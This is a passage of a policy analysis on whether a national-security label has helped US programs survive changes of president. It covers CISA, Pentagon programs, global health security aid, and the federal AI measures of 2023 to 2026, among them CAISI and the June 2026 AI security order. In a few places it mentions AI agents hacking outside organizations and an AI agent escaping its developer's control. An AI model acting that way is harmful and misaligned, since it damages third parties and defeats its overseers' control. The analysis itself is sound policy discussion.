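The Department of Homeland Security offers little evidence that a program's department protects it, whatever the program's own justification. Trump's first 2026 budget proposal asked for a 65 percent increase in the department's discretionary funds, mostly for deportations and border security, but would have cut CISA, according to MeriTalk. CISA had the same kind of national security justification as the immigration agencies Trump wanted to expand.

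The Pentagon is a better test because its defense label is undisputed. For fiscal 2027, Trump requested $1.5 trillion for national defense while proposing to cut $707 million from CISA and $1.3 billion from FEMA grants, according to Security Management's *White House Budget Proposal Would Spike Spending for Defense*. The CISA cut equals about 0.05 percent of the defense request, so a lack of money does not explain it. Trump evidently does not count the agency among the defenses he wants to expand.

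Two military programs do work similar to CISA's and BARDA's. US Cyber Command defends military networks and attacks adversaries' computer systems. The Chemical and Biological Defense Program develops protective suits, detectors, vaccines and drugs for troops. A comparison would ideally follow both budgets from 2018 to 2027, but Cyber Command's totals are misleading. Its large increase in fiscal 2024 came mostly from taking control of money the military services had managed, rather than from new spending on cyber defense.

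The growth in military spending shows that Trump favors the Pentagon, but not that every security program inside it is safe. The Chemical and Biological Defense Program costs somewhat more than $1 billion a year, or about a tenth of 1 percent of the 2027 request, so it could lose half its money without visibly changing the Pentagon's total.

In April 2025 Trump dismissed General Timothy Haugh, who led both Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, and an acting commander ran Cyber Command for the rest of the year. Haugh's military post was no safer from sudden dismissal than Chris Krebs's civilian post at CISA had been in 2020, though CISA's vacancy has lasted much longer. The Pentagon announced in February 2025 that it planned to cut its civilian workforce by 5 to 8 percent, while CISA lost 28 percent of its staff in the year to January 2026. Although this compares a target with an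 actual loss, it suggests that the Pentagon's civilian staff faced a milder version of the same pressure.

The Pentagon has bases and contractors across the country, specialized committees in both chambers of Congress, an annual authorization bill that almost always passes, and a president who wants it to grow. Because it has all these advantages at once, the comparison cannot show which of them protects its budget. At most, the evidence suggests that being in the Pentagon protects a program's funding more than it protects the program's leaders, and that a civilian agency cannot get the same advantages by calling its work defense.

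### Global health security aid

The United States also helps poorer countries detect and contain outbreaks before they spread. Presidents of both parties have called this work "global health security," and the National Security Council used to coordinate it. The program grew through two changes of party, from formal partnerships with 17 countries in 2014 to more than 50 in 2024 (KFF, *The Trump Administration's Foreign Aid Review*, 2025, updated August 2026). Trump's first administration published the government's first global health security strategy in 2019.

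Much of the work ran through the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which Trump began to dismantle in January 2025. A stop-work order froze USAID's outbreak programs along with the rest of its aid. Organizations doing the work laid off staff, and some lost funding for transporting samples and for contact tracers' phones. Within weeks, the number of USAID staff supporting outbreak responses abroad fell from about 50 to six.

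The program did get an exception on security grounds. On February 4 the State Department allowed some "life-saving services" to continue, including rapid responses to outbreaks with pandemic potential and those that posed a national security risk to Americans. Its examples included mpox and H5N1 bird flu. But KFF reports that organizations struggled to get permission to restart and then to get paid. The exemption was of little use because the people who approved the work and issued the payments had gone.

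The administration dissolved USAID and moved the remaining programs to the State Department in July 2025. Congress still appropriated $1.1 billion for work with individual countries in fiscal 2026, which was 88 percent of the fiscal 2024 amount of $1.25 billion, before inflation. The administration had asked for much less, and it also canceled or suspended other projects and contributions. These included contributions to two international funds, one for vaccine development and one for pandemic preparedness, which together had received $350 million in fiscal 2024.

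The aid continued, but on different terms. Trump withdrew Biden's 2024 strategy and replaced it with an "America First" plan for global health, under which most recipient countries are meant to become fully self-reliant. Every agreement signed so far includes health security. The plan aims to detect dangerous outbreaks within seven days and to prioritize mobilizing a response within 72 hours of detection. The administration used its own security argument to reshape the program, as it had at CISA.

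Evidence about the consequences is mixed. An internal 2025 USAID memo, written as the agency faced closure, projected that losing its health security programs could lead to more than 28,000 additional cases a year of dangerous diseases such as Ebola and Marburg. When Ebola spread in Congo in 2026, KFF found that the US government responded about as quickly as it had to the previous two outbreaks and initially provided more money. This is evidence against the claim that the capacity to respond had vanished, but a single response cannot show whether the weaker network will miss a smaller outbreak elsewhere.

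This case differs from the domestic ones because the recipients of the aid cannot vote in American elections and Trump's target was USAID as a whole. If outbreak programs had belonged to the State Department from the start, they might have lost far fewer staff. The case is therefore good evidence that a security justification does not save a program when a president abolishes the agency that runs it. It is weaker evidence about what Congress values, since legislators also protected NIH, which did not need a security argument.

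### National-security exceptions in the 2025 staffing orders

The January 2025 hiring freeze exempted security work, and so did a resignation offer made eight days after the freeze began. The government's personnel office offered most federal employees several months of paid leave if they agreed to resign. The offer excluded the armed forces, postal workers, and posts in immigration enforcement and national security, and agencies could exclude other posts.

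In practice, an exclusion lasted only as long as officials wanted it to. Employees at CISA received offers to leave, and so did employees at the Central Intelligence Agency, whose national security role is clear. The exclusions let agency heads keep people they needed but did not require them to keep anyone, and they offered little protection at an agency the administration wanted to shrink.

On March 27, 2025, Trump issued an order that used a national security designation to remove collective bargaining rights from employees at 40 agencies and subdivisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Exclusions from the Federal Service Labor-Management Relations Statutes* (2025). Federal law gives most civil servants these rights, but the president may exclude an agency if its primary function is intelligence, counterintelligence, investigative or national security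 work and if bargaining would be incompatible with national security.

The executive order *Exclusions From Federal Labor-Management Relations Programs* (Federal Register, 2025) lists both CISA and ASPR. The president thus formally classed their work among intelligence, investigative and national security functions, and their employees lost bargaining rights as a result. The order required agency heads to withdraw from pending grievance cases once the union contracts had ended. Such contracts often set procedures for reassignments and layoffs, so ending them makes an agency easier to shrink or reorganize. However, most of CISA's departures were formally voluntary, so the order probably explains few of them.

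The designation also covered many programs that officials do not usually justify as defense. The March order included the Environmental Protection Agency, the National Science Foundation and the Federal Communications Commission, as well as CDC. In August Trump added NASA, the National Weather Service and part of the patent office, according to the White House's *Further Exclusions from the Federal Labor-Management Relations Program*. The weapons office was not on the March list, but this is weak evidence of how the administration saw it, because a small office may have had no union to exclude.

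The National Treasury Employees Union sued four days after the March order. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EO 14251 "Exclusions from Federal Labor-Management Relations Programs"*, the union argued that Congress had given the president only "narrow authority" to exclude agencies and that he had exceeded it. The breadth of the list supports this argument and also makes the designation a poor measure of how much the administration valued an agency's security work, because weakening federal unions would require much the same list.

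The March 27 order also classed USAID with agencies that do intelligence, investigative or national security work. The next day, the administration notified Congress that it intended to dissolve USAID permanently.

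## AI measures with a security label and how far the precedents apply

Almost all federal measures on the risks of advanced AI date from 2022 or later, so they have been through only one change of president, in January 2025. Most had no law specifically establishing them. Officials relied on security arguments more for some than for others, which allows a rough check on whether the measures closest to national defense lasted longest.

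### What happened to Biden's measures

President Biden based most of his AI policy on an executive order of October 2023. It covered consumer protection, civil rights and jobs as well as security, and called for stronger biological safeguards, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Its most demanding provision required developers to report their largest training runs and share their safety test results. That provision relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense.

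Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Three days later, in another order, he called some existing AI policies barriers to American innovation. The reporting requirement had the strongest claim to being a national defense measure of any part of Biden's order, but it ended with the rest.

Biden's order had also required the Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI Safety and Security Board. Its members, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, advised on protecting power grids and other critical infrastructure. In January 2025 the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board's, saying it wanted to stop the misuse of resources and put national security first.

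The Commerce Department issued a global rule on AI chip exports under a 2018 export control law a week before Biden left office. The rule would have required licenses to export advanced chips to most of the world and capped sales to many friendly countries, mainly to stop China from obtaining chips through third countries. Nvidia campaigned against it. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would withdraw the rule, which it said would stifle innovation and offend countries placed in a second tier. At the same time, it issued new guidance against using chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

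Biden's older chip controls on China, from October 2022, outlasted the change of president, although Trump later loosened them. In December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, one of its more powerful chips, to approved Chinese customers.

The national security memorandum on AI, which Biden signed in October 2024, was the most clearly security-framed of these measures. The 2023 order had required it, and it was nearly 40 pages long, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. It directed agencies to recruit AI specialists and adopt the technology, and gave the new AI Safety Institute the lead on guidance for testing AI systems, according to The National Law Review.

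Trump left this memorandum in place for more than 16 months, then replaced it on June 5, 2026 with his own, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). As at CISA, the administration gave security reasons for removing a security measure. In an accompanying *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House said that Biden's version had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and left troops dangerously dependent on single suppliers.

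Trump's memorandum covers much of the same subject matter as Biden's, including recruitment, procurement and testing, and it requires AI systems in national security work to be reliable and controllable. But it gives civilian departments a smaller role. Biden (2024) addressed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* to the secretaries of commerce and health, among others. Trump left both out and assigned standard test methods to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

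The table runs from the measures that rested mainly on security to those that rested on it only partly.

| Measure | Legal basis | Fate | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security memorandum on AI, 2024 | Presidential memorandum | Replaced in June 2026 | Ideological mandates, dependence on single suppliers |
| Global chip-export rule, 2025 | Regulation under a 2018 law | Withdrawal announced in May 2025 | Burden on innovation, harm to foreign relations |
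| Homeland Security AI board, 2024 | Department decision under the 2023 order | Members dismissed in January 2025 | Misuse of resources, national security priorities |
| AI executive order, 2023 | Executive order, partly under the Defense Production Act | Revoked in January 2025 | Barriers to innovation |
| AI Safety Institute, 2023 | Department decision | Renamed CAISI in June 2025, still operating | Excessive regulation |

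The three measures with the plainest security justification all ended, while the one that lasted originally had "safety" in its name. The security label evidently did not decide which measures survived, but five cases from one change of president cannot show that it did any harm. None of the five had a founding statute, and the chip rule was so new that nobody had yet had to comply with it.

The security label may have delayed the replacement of the 2024 memorandum. When Trump revoked Biden's executive orders, he asked his national security adviser to review the security memoranda before deciding which to rescind. But the delay is weak evidence that the memorandum still had an effect, because agencies may have stopped following it long before he replaced it.

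### CAISI's record

The AI Safety Institute began work inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, after Biden's 2023 order. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover every leading developer. The institute nevertheless published reports on tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 that it ran with its British counterpart in late 2024.

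Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. He complained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security," but he gave the center a mandate that was mostly about national security. It was to test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks and look for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence in rivals' systems. In an evaluation published in September 2025, CAISI judged models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones.

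CAISI adopted a security label after its original purpose had fallen out of favor. The label may have helped save it, since Lutnick could have closed it without asking Congress, but it did not bring stable leadership. The Commerce Department hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

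By August 2026, Congress was asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its evaluations. That autumn the center got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence."

Control of the center was moving toward the White House. In the spring, Lutnick had invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage it. In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters story carried by CNA. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

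Two former officials gave the Associated Press a similar account in November. The story, which ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), describes the new reporting line as informal. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

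| Measure | January 2025 | Latest position in 2026 | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal existence | Unit of NIST, no founding law | Unit of NIST, no founding law | 100% |
| Money | Up to $10 million a year | $10 million a year | About 100% before inflation |
| Staff | No reliable count | Departures, with three senior officials due to move | No reliable figure |
| Leadership | Permanent director | Acting director since July | 0% |
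| Function | Tests of leading models, some published | No published evaluations since about August | No reliable figure |

The 100 percent for legal existence means only that the center's legal standing is no worse, because it had no statute to lose. Its budget was also small from the start. The $10 million is about one-eighth of what Britain spends on its equivalent, according to ABC News, and little more than 1 percent of Project BioShield's 2026 appropriation.

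The center's function is especially hard to judge because it has stopped publishing. It may still be doing valuable tests in private, and CNA reports that it has a role in the administration's framework for checking models before release. But legislators and researchers can no longer see what work they would be defending if the next president wanted to close it.

### The turn toward oversight in 2026

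Trump's advisers spent 2025 removing obstacles to AI development. In the spring of 2026, new models proved able to hack into computer networks. Officials then embraced the kind of government scrutiny of unreleased models that they had previously rejected, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. Trump was due to sign an order on AI security in May but postponed the signing, according to Axios.

He signed it on June 2. The order, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary review within 60 days. It would work in four steps:

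1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model," meaning one whose hacking abilities pass a certain threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests and consulting other officials.
3. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
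4. The government and the developer choose which partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get the model early.

Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create a licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) warns that the review could miss important models if major developers decline to take part, if the definition is too narrow or if 30 days is too short. The administration has sometimes been less permissive in practice. It required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, according to the same CRS report.

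Some of the order's tasks resemble those in the Biden order that Trump had revoked, so he brought back part of that policy after about 16 months, mostly in voluntary form. Since Biden's order had also contained security arguments, a visible danger seems to have changed Trump's mind.

The order also led to Gold Eagle, which the Treasury runs with CISA and the Pentagon as a clearinghouse for software flaws. The administration launched it 12 days after the order's deadline, on July 14 according to The National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. Participants report flaws, often found with the help of AI, and officials check the reports and help decide which flaws to fix first. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, said it brought "a wartime footing to the cyber domain," in a release that EIN Presswire reproduced as *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity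 Vulnerability Coordination*.

Despite the wartime language, the White House said in the release that Gold Eagle would use the government's "existing authorities and resources," and the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in fiscal 2027. At the launch, officials had not named an agency to run it day to day or explained how it would work with CISA's existing programs, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). They also gave it no power to make companies repair anything.

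In August, CISA and the Treasury released a Gold Eagle tool that sorts incoming vulnerability reports and removes duplicates before passing them to CISA's older disclosure system, according to Executive Gov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much but agreed that the program could help organizations decide what to fix first. Gold Eagle relies on the information-sharing law, which Congress keeps renewing for only short periods.

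On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls and audits for their most advanced models. The promises are voluntary, but *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, suggests that they could gradually shape what people consider reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. Trump called the arrangement "tremendous self-policing." According to ABC News, his administration has not said how it will check whether the companies comply.

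The following week Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force," according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group has 120 days to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties and the dangers of too much regulation. Its reported charter also suggests studying whether to legally require AI laboratories to notify the government of security breaches. In November the Justice Department added its own task force, aimed at foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters.

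### What the 2026 measures rest on

| Measure | Created by | Statute of its own | Money of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI security order, June 2 | President | No | No, relies on existing appropriations |
| National security memorandum, June 5 | President | No | No, subject to available appropriations |
| Gold Eagle | Agencies, under the June 2 order | No | No, uses existing resources |
| White House accord | President and six companies | No | None |
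| Super Intelligence Force | President | No | None reported |
| CAISI, under its latest name | Commerce Department | No | About $10 million a year |

A president could end any of the first five measures without asking Congress, and a commerce secretary could close or reorganize the sixth within the limits of the department's appropriations. Of the six, only the civilian testing center has a regular budget, and it began with the weakest security label.

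In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would give the center a firmer basis by putting it into law and authorizing its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill will expire in early January unless Congress passes it first.

Trump's order on the term "super intelligence" could also lead to legislation. He gave Kratsios until late November to propose a legal definition, which might replace the current definition of artificial intelligence in federal law. Arnold & Porter notes that only Congress can make that change and that the order does not require the administration to publish the proposal. A new definition would affect which technologies existing laws cover, but would not by itself create or fund a program.

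Representative Lori Trahan, who is sponsoring the renewal of the pandemic preparedness law, criticized the Super Intelligence Force for lacking a durable strategy authorized by Congress. Her objection applies equally to the June order and the accord.

### The case for a security label

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, urges governments to treat advanced AI mainly as a security problem and compares its dangers with those of nuclear weapons. It recommends deterring rivals, keeping dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and strengthening American industry. It bases these recommendations on the size of the threat and does not promise that a security framing would make policies last. But its premise supports the argument that such policies could last, because a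 president who dislikes regulating business may still want to prevent attacks.

Trump's record offers some support for giving AI measures a security label. He revoked an order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI and later signed one on "innovation and security" that included some of the same tasks. His commerce secretary kept the government's AI testing center but removed "safety" from its name. A policymaker who wanted this administration to test AI models in 2026 would have been wise to emphasize cybersecurity.

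Winning a president's approval is easier than keeping a program going after he leaves. The only evidence so far is that one president changed his own mind, and nobody knows how his successor will treat the order. The same president also created CISA and later turned against it.

Project BioShield suggests that the security label is better used to win a permanent law and long-term funding. Its supporters used the fear that followed the anthrax letters to get both. Supporters of AI measures may have a similar opportunity while the recent hacking incidents are fresh. The administration has mostly responded with executive action, and Congress has not yet backed any of the 2026 measures with a statute or a multiyear fund.

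Incoming administrations have repeatedly closed or emptied the White House units for biological threats, a less encouraging precedent for the hope that closeness to the president would help CAISI. Moving CAISI's senior staff to the White House may give them more influence under Trump but make their work easier for the next president to abolish.

### The case against it

Some critics think security framing would weaken AI policy even if it helped the policy survive. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argue in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI as a race between nations could make international cooperation harder and lead developers to neglect safety. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that claims about an AI arms race have already encouraged people to accept lower safety standards for military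 systems.

Trump's June memorandum shows how easily a security argument can be used to speed up AI adoption. He told national security agencies to adopt the most advanced models "without delay" and complained that earlier rules had slowed them down. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and gives agencies little guidance on protecting them. Supporters can answer that slow adoption is itself a security risk if rivals move faster. Both sides are then arguing about what security requires, as the administration and its critics did over CISA's "core mission."

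A security label can also be used against restrictions that a developer places on its own products. Under the memorandum, agencies must make sure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The approval requirement has a sound military reason, since a supplier should not be able to switch off a system during a battle. But a company that discovers a dangerous fault in a model might want to change it quickly, and it would first need the government's approval.

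Security framing may leave out dangers that don't come from an attacker. The Congressional Research Service sees a shift from AI safety, which includes making systems follow human values, toward protecting AI from outside threats such as cyberattacks. Biodefense officials faced the same problem when the pandemic staff joined a weapons directorate in 2018. An AI agent escaping its developer's control is more like an influenza pandemic than a smallpox attack, because it can happen without an attacker.

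This objection has limits, because legislators could write accidents and loss of control into an AI security law, as they wrote natural outbreaks into BARDA's. The June order is much narrower, since its tests for covered models concern cyber capabilities.

Secrecy is another drawback. The tests for covered models are classified, and the NSA's director decides which models qualify. Classifying the tests is sensible if publishing them would help attackers or let developers train a model to pass, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the process works. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" would set policy for the public's benefit. Such experts have less influence when they cannot see the test results.

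### Where the older programs are a useful guide

The security case for AI measures depends on people feeling threatened, as it did for biodefense. The White House turned to oversight only after models such as Mythos demonstrated their hacking ability, despite years of earlier warnings. A year or two without a serious incident could make the same measures look unnecessary. In biosecurity, funding already lags behind stated concern. The Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington research group, found that federal biosecurity spending peaked in 2024 and fell slightly in Trump's first year back in office, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The group also found that his budget proposals did not match his administration's language.

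AI policy also depends on a small number of officials. Two CAISI directors left within about four months, and the June order gave demanding tasks to offices that received no new money for them. A former White House expert on outbreaks told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the administration had "kneecapped" its ability to make any policy with "staying power" by losing so many specialists. The expert was talking about biosecurity, but the same loss of experience could leave a future president with too few people who know how to carry out an AI order.

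Partisan association is an equally familiar risk. Republicans came to connect AI "safety" with Biden and censorship, much as Trump connected CISA with the 2020 election. Trump has now tied the 2026 measures to his own term, "super intelligence," and in October he posted that the White House regards anyone who says "artificial intelligence" as "THE ENEMY." A Democratic president would have an obvious reason to drop Trump's term, and might also drop the programs that carry it.

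Trouble could come sooner. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* predicts that the new Democratic majorities in Congress will investigate what technology companies did over the past two years. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, has already questioned whether the Super Intelligence Force will produce real protections or just public relations. If the new majorities see the accord as a favor to the president's allies, its security language is unlikely to persuade them. They could also decide that the country needs stronger rules and write parts of the accord into law.

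### Where the comparison may mislead

The government knows much less about the technology it wants to oversee than it did in the older cases. It has run its own biodefense laboratories for decades, but private companies build the leading AI models and hold most of the relevant expertise. In July 2025 OpenAI brought more than 50 government experts to its headquarters to discuss biological defense, and it has since offered officials a special version of its model for that work. If a developer stops cooperating, a federal testing program can therefore become ineffective even with the same budget and staff.

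The companies' expertise could also make some safety work more durable. If a president closed CAISI, developers could keep testing their own models, whereas nobody would have kept inspecting chemical plants for the government. Private tests would be less independent, though, and a developer could weaken them under commercial pressure without telling anyone.

AI also changes too quickly for the older programs' timetables. BioShield officials may wait ten years for a vaccine, but an AI test can become outdated within months. Writing detailed tests into a statute would protect them from a hostile president but might also preserve outdated ones. Trump's memorandum addresses this by requiring agencies to review their guidance every year. This flexibility is useful, but it gives officials the same discretion that let them shrink CISA without changing its statute. A law could reduce this conflict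 by requiring testing and publication while letting experts choose the tests.

The speed of AI progress also makes a gap in policy more harmful. About 16 months passed between Biden's order and Trump's partial replacement, and models gained serious hacking abilities during that time. A biodefense program that paused for as long would probably face much the same list of diseases when it resumed.

Frequent incidents might keep political support for AI measures stronger than support for biodefense, which has to last through long periods without an attack. AI agents hacked outside organizations several times in the summer of 2026, and the White House accord followed soon afterward. But frequent cyberattacks did not stop Trump from trying to cut CISA. Repeated incidents can also come to seem routine. Incidents are most likely to protect a program if the public can see that it handled them well,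 which is difficult when the program has stopped publishing.

The largest difference may be the role of industry. A company that sells anthrax vaccine wants the government to buy more of it, so it has a reason to defend the program. AI developers sell mostly to customers other than the government, and oversight can delay their products. But testing can also reassure those customers and place similar burdens on competitors. OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, while Nvidia fought the chip-export rule. Companies may defend a voluntary testing center for years and still oppose a law that would let the center delay a release.
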